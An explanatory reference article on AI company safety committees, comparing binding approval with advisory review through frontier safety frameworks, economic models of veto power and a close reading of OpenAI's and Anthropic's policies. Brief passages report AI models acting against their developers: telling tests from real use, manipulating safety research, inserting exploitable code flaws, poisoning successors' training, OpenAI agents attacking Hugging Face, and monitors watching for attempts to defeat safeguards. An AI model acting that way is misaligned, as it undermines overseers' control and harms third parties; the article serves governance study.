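# Safety committees inside AI companies: when their approval binds and when it does not

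## What is a safety committee in an AI company, and what makes its approval binding?

A safety committee is a standing body, inside an AI company or attached to it, that reviews the safety of a model or product before someone decides whether to release it. (A model is the trained program at the core of a product such as ChatGPT.) Companies give these bodies names such as ethics board, advisory group or governance board, but the name does not reliably show how much power a body has. Some have approval power, which is the right to hold a release until they approve it. Others carry out an advisory review, whose conclusion the decision-maker may reject.

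Commercial pressure is the main reason to have a safety committee. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) call the decision to deploy a model decisive, because many harms come from accidents or misuse and the company can still stop before deployment. They add that the need to earn money may lead a company to cut corners on safety. A committee allows people who, ideally, have no launch date to meet to review the decision.

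### Frontier safety frameworks

The standard for the review is often a frontier safety framework, which is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. The first such policy appeared in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compares the twelve policies that existed at the time. Nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight set them for halting development.

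Much of the content takes the form of if-then commitments, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) traces to the analyst Holden Karnofsky. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of a developer committing to add stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

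Somebody has to judge whether a model meets a framework, but that need not be a committee. At Cohere, a Canadian developer, the chief executive has delegated final authority over releases to the chief scientist, according to the policy that METR's comparison quotes. Many of the measures are also voluntary, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary promises inconsistently.

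### From training to launch

Suppose a company sets out to build a model called Heron. In pre-training, its engineers feed Heron enormous amounts of text and images for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Whoever controls the chips could refuse to let pre-training begin.

During training, engineers save copies of the unfinished model and test them. Microsoft's framework calls for checks for warning signs during pre-training, after it and again before deployment. A bad result can be a reason to stop the work. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has committed to pausing further development of a model if it cannot reach the necessary level of security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits this commitment in grading the company's procedures for go/no-go decisions.

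The engineers then refine Heron for use, alternating training with tests, and safety testers try to get it to do the most dangerous things it can. Their results go to the reviewers, who could reject the evidence or ask for more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns, however, that test results before deployment do not reliably predict real-world risk, and that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use.

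Heron may already be in use inside the company by this time. Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, before or without public release. Anthropic, for instance, has said that its Mythos model was widely used inside the company during the later stages of development. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) explain that even without a public release, a model that pursues unintended goals, or that an attacker has compromised, could manipulate safety research, slip exploitable flaws into code or poison the training data of its successors.

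In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. California has since required large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside oversight was still limited a year later. Someone could block Heron's internal use before it begins if the company's rules require a review at that stage. A committee that first meets in the week of the public launch is too late to prevent that use.

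The next stage is the launch, where many companies have a launch gate, a point that a model may not pass until stated checks are complete. Besides approving or refusing a full launch, the company could offer Heron to a few customers first, or keep it on its own servers and sell access that it can later cut off. If it publishes Heron's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall them, so any later refusal comes too late for that version.

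Reviewers could also object after launch, when the company updates Heron or connects it to new tools. Amazon promises in its framework to run new tests before any major update that could meaningfully enhance a model's capabilities. In practice, the stages are less distinct, particularly for AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps with little supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that agents blur the boundaries between development, testing and deployment, and that pre-deployment tests alone don't reliably predict how agents will behave in operation.

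### Four kinds of body

In an advisory staff group, employees study a model and make a recommendation. Examples include Microsoft's AETHER committee, which advises the company's leadership on AI, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Employees hear about problems early and know how the company works. But Schuett and colleagues point out that senior managers can disband an internal body at will, and that its members have less protection from reprisals if they argue for something unwelcome.

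An executive launch gate leaves the decision with managers. At Amazon, senior leaders review the test of a model's safeguards as part of a go/no-go decision. At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates accept or reject a recommendation to deploy. A refusal at this level will normally stop a launch, but the people deciding may also be responsible for revenue and schedule.

A committee of the board of directors ranks above the chief executive, whom the directors can replace. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, a working group decides which risks to raise, and the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. OpenAI also has a board committee for safety. In December 2026 the White House announced that six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) would aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's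 *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Such a committee would review compliance with a voluntary accord rather than approve releases. Directors often work part-time and depend on management for information.

An outside trust or panel has the most distance from the company. The best-known is Meta's Oversight Board, whose members contract with a separate company funded by a trust that Meta funds. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues could name no other ethics board whose decisions were binding in practice. The Oversight Board's rulings concern posts on Facebook and Instagram, not the release of models. Other outsiders have narrower roles. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors. The four organisations that OpenAI engaged in late 2026 to examine its models and safeguards get deep access and report what they find, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens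 AI safety agreement with four firms*. Outsiders have less information than insiders because they see only public material and whatever the company chooses to share.

### Four powers

Committees of the same kind can have different powers. A committee with the power to advise can, at most, require the decision-maker to listen. One with the power to delay can hold back a release for a fixed time or until someone has dealt with a stated concern. One with the power to refuse can block a release unless it changes its mind or a higher authority overrules it. One with the power to order changes can set terms for the release. Under Meta's framework, for example, a leadership team can ask for more testing, require further safeguards or approve the model.

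The power to delay a release can amount to the power to refuse it, depending on who decides when the delay ends. If the committee decides whether the company has met its concern, it can hold the release indefinitely, but if the chief executive decides, the committee can only postpone it. The wording of the committee's power also matters, because someone else can turn down a request for a delay. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave the board committee "the authority to delay a release", while O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, quotes its chair, Zico Kolter, as saying that it can "request delays".

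The power to order changes may be the easiest to use, since a committee that can only approve or reject a product must either let a flawed one through or block it. OpenAI's committee also has this power under a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

### Six conditions for a binding approval

An approval binds if the company cannot, in practice, release the model without it. Six conditions make that likely. They are based largely on design questions that Schuett and colleagues raise, but the list is this reference's own and not a published standard.

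1. The release falls within the committee's scope. Google DeepMind's framework calls for a risk assessment at the first external deployment of a new frontier model, and for later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Whoever decides what counts as "meaningful" also decides whether a later version gets an assessment.

2. The default is to wait. The default rule settles what happens if the committee says nothing. For models in Nvidia's highest risk tier, an independent committee should approve a detailed risk assessment, so silence ought to leave the model where it is (though "should" is softer than "must"). Under a bare power to delay, silence lets the launch go ahead, and an overworked committee consents by doing nothing.

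3. The committee gets complete information in time. A company can withhold facts, send them late or bury them in long documents. The police-equipment maker Axon had an ethics board with two official meetings a year. In 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first, and nine of its eleven members resigned.

4. Nobody can remove or punish members for refusing. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve three-year terms, renewable twice, and a committee of the board itself recommends renewals and removals. An employee in a staff group may depend for promotion on the managers whose launch is under review.

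5. Overrides and waivers go on record and need a higher authority. An override is a decision by a higher authority to go ahead despite a refusal or an adverse recommendation. A waiver is a decision that a particular release need not meet, or need not undergo, a required check. Schuett and colleagues suggest a contract under which the directors can override an ethics board only by the same voting majority as the board reached. If two-thirds of the board refused, two-thirds of the directors would have to overrule it. Without such a rule, the manager who wants the launch might be able to grant the waiver.

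6. Going ahead without approval has a consequence. A contract between a company and an outside board can set a financial penalty for ignoring a decision.

The last condition is the hardest to meet inside a company. Schuett and colleagues consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. Even an outside board with a contract cannot force the company to obey, since the worst legal result is liability. An internal committee therefore relies on the company's own discipline, publicity, resignations, or staff who threaten to leave.

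Strength on one condition does not make up for weakness on another. For example, a committee with a firm veto over new models cannot block a release that the company classes as an update. Even when every condition is met, members may approve a dangerous model or be unwilling to use their power. Stokel-Walker likewise distinguishes having a legal right to intervene from actually intervening.

### Erosion and open repeal

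A company can take power away from a committee by openly changing the rule, which leaves a record. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its commitment to pause development if safety measures were inadequate. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the company cited collective action problems, meaning roughly that one developer gains little by holding back while its rivals press on. Anyone could compare the old text with the new one. California law now requires large developers to publish a material change to their framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

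Erosion, as this reference defines it, is the loss of a review's power to change decisions while the rule that created it remains. Suppose a rule at the company behind Heron requires the committee to approve every new model. The company calls the next version an update, and the committee never sees it. For the version after that, it sends the committee several hundred pages on the evening before launch. Later it replaces a member who had objected. The rule's wording has not changed, but the approval has lost its scope, its information and its independence in turn.

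*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reviews work by the governance researcher Jonas Schuett, who has argued that the high cost of pausing development gives companies a strong incentive to comply only superficially. Outsiders have little means of checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no standardised external audits and few external assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because most frameworks are recent and public information is scarce.

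## Why does it matter whether a committee must approve or only advises?

A company earns the revenue from a launch but usually pays for only part of any harm that follows. It can therefore agree with its safety committee about how dangerous a release is and still want to go ahead when the committee does not. The company can then override the committee's objection unless it needs the committee's approval.

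### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that engineers find a flaw in Heron shortly before launch. Fixing it would remove the danger, but releasing Heron now rather than after the fix is worth 50 million dollars to the company. If the flaw causes an accident, it would do 1,000 million dollars of harm. The company would bear 20 percent of this, or 200 million, through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people would bear the rest.

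Let p be the probability that releasing now causes the harm. The company expects to gain 50 − 200p million dollars by not waiting, which is positive when p is below 25 percent. A committee that counts the whole harm instead calculates a gain of 50 − 1,000p million dollars, which is positive only when p is below 5 percent.

| Probability of harm | Company's expected gain (millions) | Expected gain counting all harm (millions) | Result if the committee advises | Result if the committee must approve |
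|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 46 | 30 | Release | Release |
| 10% | 30 | −50 | Release | Wait |
| 20% | 10 | −150 | Release | Wait |
| 30% | −10 | −250 | Wait | Wait |

Approval power changes the outcome only when the risk is between 5 and 25 percent. Below 5 percent everyone wants to release, and above 25 percent waiting is in the company's own interest, so advice leads to the same result as approval power. Advice can still change the decision when managers have misjudged the risk. If they believe it is 10 percent and the committee shows them that it is 30 percent, they will wait without being forced to. But if the true figure is 15 percent, they can accept everything in the committee's report and release Heron anyway. The company's expected gain is then 20 million dollars, while the expected loss to other people is 120 million.

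The size of this band depends on how much of the harm the company bears. If the company bore all of the harm, both thresholds would be 5 percent and advice would be enough. If it bore only 5 percent of the harm, it would release Heron at any probability short of certainty.

So far, the committee has known the true probability. Suppose instead that its report shows half the true figure. A true risk of 10 percent then appears as 5 percent, which is the committee's limit, so it approves releases with a true risk of up to 10 percent. If the true risk is 8 percent, for example, it approves a release with an expected harm of 80 million dollars for a gain of 50 million. If the report showed only a fifth of the true figure, the committee would approve everything up to 25 percent. Its veto would never block a release that managers would want if they knew the true risk.

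The committee might also undervalue the launch. If it counts only half the benefit, or 25 million dollars, it refuses once the chance of harm reaches 2.5 percent. Refusing between 2.5 and 5 percent is a mistake. At 4 percent, for example, the expected harm is 40 million dollars, less than the 50 million the company gives up by waiting.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their theory, a superior can overrule a subordinate, but she must spend time and effort learning about the projects he proposes. She chooses the project she prefers if she is well informed. Otherwise, she rubber-stamps his proposal because her own choice might turn out worse, which gives him the real authority.

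In their model, the superior's expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the cost of her investigation. B is the value to her of the project she likes best, and E is the probability that she learns enough to choose it. Otherwise, she depends on the subordinate, who has a project to propose with probability e. His favourite project gives her, on average, a fraction α of B. The closer their aims, the nearer α is to 1 and the less she loses by relying on him.

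A committee with approval power is in the superior's position, and the team that wants to launch is in the subordinate's. The committee in the example kept its formal authority when it saw halved probabilities. But when the true risk was between 5 and 10 percent, the report determined the decision, so whoever prepared the report had the real authority.

Overload and urgency both shift real authority towards the subordinate. A superior with too many matters to supervise cannot learn much about each one. Investigation also delays the product, and if the product will soon be obsolete, she does better to approve it after a quick look. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who get involved only once the documents arrive usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. A committee that reviews a model days before its launch is in a similar position.

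Even so, the right to refuse is useful to a committee that knows little. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which one possible project would harm the superior. If the subordinate can prove facts about the projects, rather than just assert them, the superior can withhold approval until he produces evidence that rules out the harmful one. Heron's committee could likewise withhold approval until the team shows that the risk is below 5 percent. An advisory committee can ask for the same evidence, but the launch can go ahead without it.

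An advisory body can also have real authority if the person it advises knows less than it does. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, analyse a decision-maker who consults an informed but biased adviser about whether to accept a project. If the decision-maker has no information of her own and the adviser's bias is small, the result is the same as if the adviser made the decision. If the bias is large and she would have rejected the project without advice, she ignores him. Their adviser is too keen to accept, but the logic applies in reverse to a committee that is keener to refuse than the chief executive.

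Suppose Heron's committee says only "release" or "wait", and the chief executive cannot check its reasons. From "wait", the chief executive learns that the risk is above 5 percent but not how far above, and so has to go by the average risk in cases where the committee gives that answer. If that average is 30 percent, the chief executive will follow the advice, even when the true risk is 6 percent, but if it is 12 percent, the chief executive will release. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, allows the company's leadership to approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The group could still have real authority if leaders relied on its judgement, but it would lose it once they formed a different view of the risk or stopped trusting the group.

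One argument for advisory review is that people may be more open with a committee that cannot stop them. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from his superior's tells her less if she can overrule him, because a better-informed superior is more likely to do so. An advisory committee might therefore learn about a flaw that a committee with a veto would not. But between 5 and 25 percent in the example, this knowledge would not stop the release.

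### How a veto can work without being used

If a team knows what the committee will refuse, it can change the product before asking for approval. Suppose Heron's risk is 15 percent, and a stopgap costing 30 million dollars would cut it to 1 percent without delaying the launch. Left to itself, the company skips the stopgap, because it expects to gain 20 million dollars without it and 18 million with it. If the committee must approve the release, the company can't launch Heron as it is. It can gain 18 million with the stopgap or nothing by waiting for the full fix, so it pays for the stopgap, and the committee approves the release without having refused anything. Counting all the harm, an expected loss of 100 million dollars becomes an expected gain of 10 million.

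Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, explain the general theory using the US president's veto. They place policies on a line and let Congress make an offer that the president can accept or reject. Suppose, using invented numbers, that current policy is at 0, the president's ideal is 3 and Congress's ideal is 10. The president will accept anything up to 6, which is as far from 3 as current policy is. If Congress lacks the votes to override a veto, it proposes 6 instead of 10. The president signs, and the veto power has moved the law by four points without being used. Cameron and McCarty therefore conclude that we can learn nothing about the veto's power from the number of vetoes, and the same caution applies to a safety committee with no recorded refusals.

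Presidents do veto some bills, partly because Congress misjudges what they will accept, according to Cameron in *The Presidential Veto*. Between 1945 and 1992, presidents vetoed only about 2 percent of enactments, but the rate was as high as 20 percent for very important ones when different parties controlled the presidency and Congress. Cameron suggests that the "silent tempering" of bills may matter more than the vetoes, but he cannot measure its overall effect because there has never been a president without a veto for comparison.

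Merger control provides more direct evidence. A 2007 Deloitte survey of legal professionals for the UK's Office of Fair Trading, described in a VoxEU column, found that companies abandoned or altered about five mergers for every one that the authorities blocked or modified. The column treats this ratio as a lower bound, although the ratio rests on what lawyers remembered and reported. *Wider Benefits of Competition Policy and Enforcement*, a later literature review by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, also found that deterrence is worth a multiple of the direct effect of enforcement, but acknowledged that precise estimates are difficult. An internal committee's veto probably has a smaller effect, because these authorities have legal powers and the companies they regulate cannot dismiss them.

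A veto can make a product team more careful only if the team knows the committee's standard early enough to act on it and believes the committee would refuse. A veto can also make people less careful. Garfagnini and colleagues compare advice with a vote in which both parties must agree to accept a project. The biased party votes for acceptance more readily than it would if deciding alone, because the other party can still block the project. A product team might similarly submit a weak safety case and leave the committee to find the problems.

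### When the chief executive can replace the committee

A chief executive who can dismiss the committee seems able to get round any veto. In *Informal Authority in Organizations*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) start from the similar premise that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, and argue that formal authority therefore exists only at the top. But a boss can still delegate decisions informally, through an understanding that both sides keep because they would lose more in future dealings by breaking it than they would gain now.

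Whether the veto has any force therefore depends on the cost of overruling it. Suppose that dismissing Heron's committee would cost the company 30 million dollars in resignations, bad publicity and lost trust. Overruling the committee gains the company 50 − 200p million dollars, which is more than 30 million only if p is below 10 percent. So the veto holds when p is between 10 and 25 percent, even though the chief executive could remove every member. If dismissal cost more than 40 million, the veto would hold over the whole range from 5 to 25 percent. If dismissal cost nothing, the veto would have no more effect than advice.

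In this example, the company gains least from an override when the release is most dangerous. That is reassuring, but the sums at stake may be much larger. If releasing now were worth 500 million dollars, the company would gain at least 300 million by overruling a refusal, and a cost of 30 million would not deter it. A more compliant replacement might also approve later launches, which makes dismissing the committee even more attractive.

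Rules about membership can make it harder for a company to get around a committee by removing its members. Schuett and colleagues recommend that a company be able to remove an ethics board member only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a violation of the board's code of conduct. A determined company could still change those rules, but it would take time and people would probably notice.

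### When the committee does not bear the cost of delay

Committee members who lose nothing when a launch is delayed may refuse too often, and people who see themselves as guardians of a mission can do so with good intentions. The committee that counted only half the benefit wrongly refused releases with a risk between 2.5 and 5 percent. Each of these refusals wasted at most 25 million dollars in expectation, whereas a release at just under 25 percent causes an expected net loss of almost 200 million. That comparison favours approval power, but low-risk releases may be much more common than high-risk ones. A refusal at 3 percent wastes 20 million dollars and a refusal at 10 percent saves 50 million, so three refusals at 3 percent waste 10 million more than one refusal at 10 percent saves.

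The example also left out the benefit to users. If having Heron early would be worth another 50 million dollars to them, a committee that counted every benefit and harm would allow the release at any risk up to 10 percent, so refusing at 7 percent would be a mistake.

Economic theory does not settle how often a veto is worth these drawbacks. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that keeping a veto usually leaves a superior worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication*, however, finds that a veto is better than delegation if it leads the subordinate to drop poor projects that he would otherwise carry out, and if such projects are likely enough. Both results concern the superior's payoff, not harm to the public. *Externalities, Communication and the Allocation of Decision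 Rights* recommends that when decisions harm other members of an organisation, control should go to the party with the most at stake. By extension, a committee that represents the public has a strong claim to a veto over releases that could cause very large harm, and a weaker one over routine updates.

The US Food and Drug Administration can veto a drug but does not share the revenue from approving it. In an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies the agency, rejects the charge that it overreaches, citing its flexibility on HIV and cancer drugs. He argues that its concern for its reputation makes it strict in some conditions and accommodating in others. His examples show that a body with a veto need not refuse by habit, though they do not show how many good drugs the agency has delayed. Employees on an internal committee have more reason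 to approve than a regulator does, since they may own shares in the company and work with the people whose launch they are holding up. An outside panel is therefore more likely to refuse too often.

The cost of a mistaken refusal also depends on what happens next. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov 2004) proves that, in a setting without payments, a superior can use a veto to achieve any outcome compatible with the subordinate's incentives if she can choose the default that follows a refusal. In the example, a refusal delays Heron until the fix is ready. If it ended the project, a mistaken refusal would cost the company far more than 50 million dollars. If it only postponed the launch by a week, with no fix, the company would lose a week's revenue and the public would face the same risk.

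## Who can stop a release under the companies' written rules?

OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025), gives the final decision on a release to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. An internal committee gives advice and the board can reverse the decision, but the policy does not require the chief executive to get anyone's approval first.

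The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appears to be still in force in December 2026. When the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August, it promised to "evolve" the policy in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In September, it still used the framework's thresholds to classify a new model in *Path to Astra*. The company's list of safety announcements, *Safety*, shows no new version among the entries from 7 October to 9 November.

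### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, step by step

If OpenAI were the company behind Heron, its staff would first ask whether the framework covers the release. OpenAI limits the framework to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three capabilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. The flaw in the earlier example would do $1 billion of harm, which is far too little to count as severe. OpenAI has other safety processes for lesser harms.

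Within those limits, the framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights. It covers minor updates and smaller models derived from an existing one only if their capabilities have grown unexpectedly. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has the final say. The reviewers therefore decide whether a release is only a minor update, provided that someone brings them the question.

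Heron next goes through the automated capability tests that every covered model must take. The pass marks are set in advance, and the results go to SAG in a Capabilities Report. SAG can conclude whether Heron has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. The two thresholds are High and Critical. In biology, a model has High capability if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological weapon. It has Critical capability if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole process of making a weapon without human help.

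If Heron reaches the High threshold, SAG also receives a Safeguards Report. This sets out the ways in which the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that the safeguards work and the risk that remains. SAG then has three options:

- It can find that the safeguards are sufficient and recommend deployment.
- It can ask for more evidence about how well they work.
- It can find that they are insufficient and recommend stronger safeguards or a different kind of release, for example to fewer customers.

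None of these is a plain refusal. The third comes closest, but even then SAG's task is to propose conditions under which the release could go ahead. OpenAI also asks it to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This may lead to better advice, since a product team can act on a specific demand more easily than on a refusal. But a member who thinks no safeguard would be enough has to argue for a result that is not on the list.

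All of SAG's recommendations then go to Leadership, OpenAI's term for the chief executive or a designated person. Leadership makes the go/no-go decision, can accept any remaining risk, and can decide without SAG's participation. The framework adds that SAG cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by endless delay. By default, then, a release can go ahead if SAG says nothing. SAG can ask for another month of tests on Heron, but it has no right to make the launch wait for the results.

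Leadership also appoints SAG's members, who are themselves leaders within OpenAI, for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them. The chair, whom Leadership appoints as well, makes any final decision the group needs, including what to recommend if the members disagree about Heron. A chief executive who disliked SAG's advice could get a different group within a year by letting the members' terms run out instead of dismissing them.

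The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI's board sits above Leadership. Under the framework, the SSC has "visibility" into the process and can review decisions and require information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. This is real authority over the chief executive, but Leadership's decision stands unless the directors intervene.

### The company's promise and the committee's advice

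Some sentences in the Preparedness Framework are much stricter than the procedure. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. For Critical capability, the guidelines for all three categories call for halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Someone who read only these sentences might conclude that an adverse SAG finding blocks the release.

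However, the promise binds the company, and the chief executive decides on the company's behalf whether it has been kept. SAG assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, but it can only make a recommendation. Suppose that SAG finds Heron's safeguards too weak and the chief executive disagrees. The chief executive can release Heron and maintain that OpenAI has kept its promise, because the framework gives no number for "sufficiently" and gives Leadership the final decision. The promise still has some value, because a chief executive who overrules SAG has to claim that the risk is low enough, which is harder to defend than a claim that the launch is worth the risk.

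OpenAI can also lower its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This is the closest the framework comes to a rule for waivers. But the clause refers only to "we" when it states who may make the adjustment, so SAG has no special power to block it.

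SAG does have the last word on two matters. It settles unclear cases of coverage, and it approves the threat models, which are the company's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. Threat models determine which tests the staff run and what counts as a dangerous result, so SAG can influence many releases through them long before launch. OpenAI uses the words "approves" and "final determination" for these two matters, but "recommend" for the release itself.

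### Use inside the company

SAG can review an OpenAI model even if no customer will ever use it. The framework covers significant AI agents that only OpenAI's staff will use, if they represent a substantial increase in capability. OpenAI may also choose an unfinished version of a model for review if it forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk during development.

The safeguards OpenAI then requires depend on the type of danger. For High capability in cybersecurity, it calls for safeguards against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, before large-scale internal deployment. For High capability in biology, it calls for safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, though security controls against theft apply earlier. For High capability in AI research, the guidelines list only security controls. So if Heron were dangerous because of its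 knowledge of biology, staff could start using it before the safeguards against misuse were ready. This difference makes some sense because OpenAI's employees are less likely than the general public to include a would-be terrorist. The lack of any specific safeguard beyond security for a model that speeds up AI research is harder to explain, because such a model would be used mostly in the company's own laboratory.

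OpenAI added stricter rules for training and testing after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Under the system it described in August, automated monitors check the most capable models for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

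This is the opposite of SAG's default rule, which lets Leadership proceed when SAG is uncertain. When the monitors raise an alarm, the work stops if there is uncertainty. Pausing one training run also costs much less than delaying a launch, which may be why OpenAI lets staff do it without asking the chief executive. The rule covers suspicious behaviour by a model that is already running, so it gives nobody a say over whether the model goes on sale.

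OpenAI has since moved towards requiring evidence before training continues. In late September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Ideally, the documents would amount to safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

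By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review that a model needs before it can advance from one stage to the next. This review is a launch gate in the sense used here, and it applies to internal deployment as well as public release. OpenAI says that the SSC oversees the resulting determinations and that they "may" be reviewed with SAG, which leaves open whether SAG sees a given decision. The gate could therefore hold back a model more firmly than the 2025 procedure while giving SAG a smaller part in the decision.

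### How OpenAI records an override

If the chief executive overruled SAG on Heron, SAG's advice would be on record. OpenAI promises to document the reports that SAG receives, its decision and its reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of SAG's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. An employee who saw a recommendation to wait, followed by a launch, would have reason to suspect that SAG had been overruled.

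The framework does not likewise require a record of why Leadership rejected the advice. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, which should provide some of the same information. But it can redact or summarise that reasoning, and it does not promise to disclose that SAG disagreed. The public could read a plausible explanation of why Heron was safe enough without learning that the company's own reviewers had disagreed.

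Employees can report suspected violations of the framework through OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, and the company promises to investigate and to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" when it substantiates a report. Reporting would help if staff had hidden test results from SAG or skipped a required test. It would do little if Leadership openly rejected SAG's advice. The framework allows this, so an employee could complain that the decision was reckless but would have no breach of procedure to report.

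### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI wrote its second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It sets a much lower bar for the harms it covers: a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident. Heron's flaw would be right at this threshold. The framework applies to released models and, in some cases, to internal use, where the concern is that a model might get around human control.

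Under the central rule, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels without further measures to reduce it. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved" for continued development and internal use, and OpenAI may deploy it, but OpenAI does not specify there who gives this approval. OpenAI refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework for the details of its deployment decisions, and in that appendix Leadership decides and SAG advises. The newer document therefore widens the range of harms that the company must consider without giving a new body the right to refuse.

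OpenAI's rules do improve the record by requiring the company to document, for each covered model, why the risk is acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. For example, if OpenAI justified releasing Heron because only vetted customers would have access, the document should show that the justification needs to be reconsidered if access is opened to everyone. Recommendations from SAG and outside experts inform the justification "as available and appropriate", so the company can again proceed without them.

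One category, harmful manipulation, has no effective threshold before launch. OpenAI describes its approach to this risk, which includes using a model to interfere in elections, as exploratory, and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. There may be good technical reasons for this, since an influence campaign depends on how people use a model over time. But a committee that wanted to hold back Heron because of this risk would have no agreed test result to cite.

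Under the framework's section on allocating responsibility, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's directors "exercise systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes. They may have further powers under company law, but the framework does not explicitly give them the right to refuse a release in Europe.

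The meaning of "oversight" is also unclear in the rules for changing the framework. SAG, several senior officers and the executive leadership can all propose a change, and the legal department runs the process. OpenAI then presents material changes to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight", and publishes them with a justification within 30 days. The passage is headed "Update and approval process" but doesn't identify who approves changes. A director could presumably object, but the text leaves unclear whether OpenAI would then have to delay the change. The approver is clearer for the Preparedness Framework, where SAG reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and Leadership decides. The person who can reject SAG's advice on a release can therefore also approve a change to SAG's role, unless the board steps in.

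### Anthropic

Anthropic's equivalent policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), has contained no commitment to pause since Anthropic rewrote it as version 3.0 in February 2026. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause development whenever it sees fit, even if the RSP does not require it.

A freedom to pause is much weaker than a duty to pause. Any company may stop work on its own product, so the clarification that Anthropic may pause gives management no new power. It also doesn't entitle a safety committee or an employee to demand a pause. Its practical use is probably to prevent a misreading of the RSP. If someone inside the company argues that Anthropic should go ahead with any model that meets the RSP's requirements, a person who favours waiting can at least cite the clarification and reply that the policy sets a minimum.

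Anthropic also has a separate policy on reporting non-compliance with the RSP and protecting those who report it from retaliation. An updated version, released internally in February 2026 and published in March, expanded the reporting channels and let employees inquire informally about possible violations. Informal inquiries should help with borderline cases, such as when an engineer suspects that a test was inadequate but wants to check whether the RSP required a better one before making an accusation.

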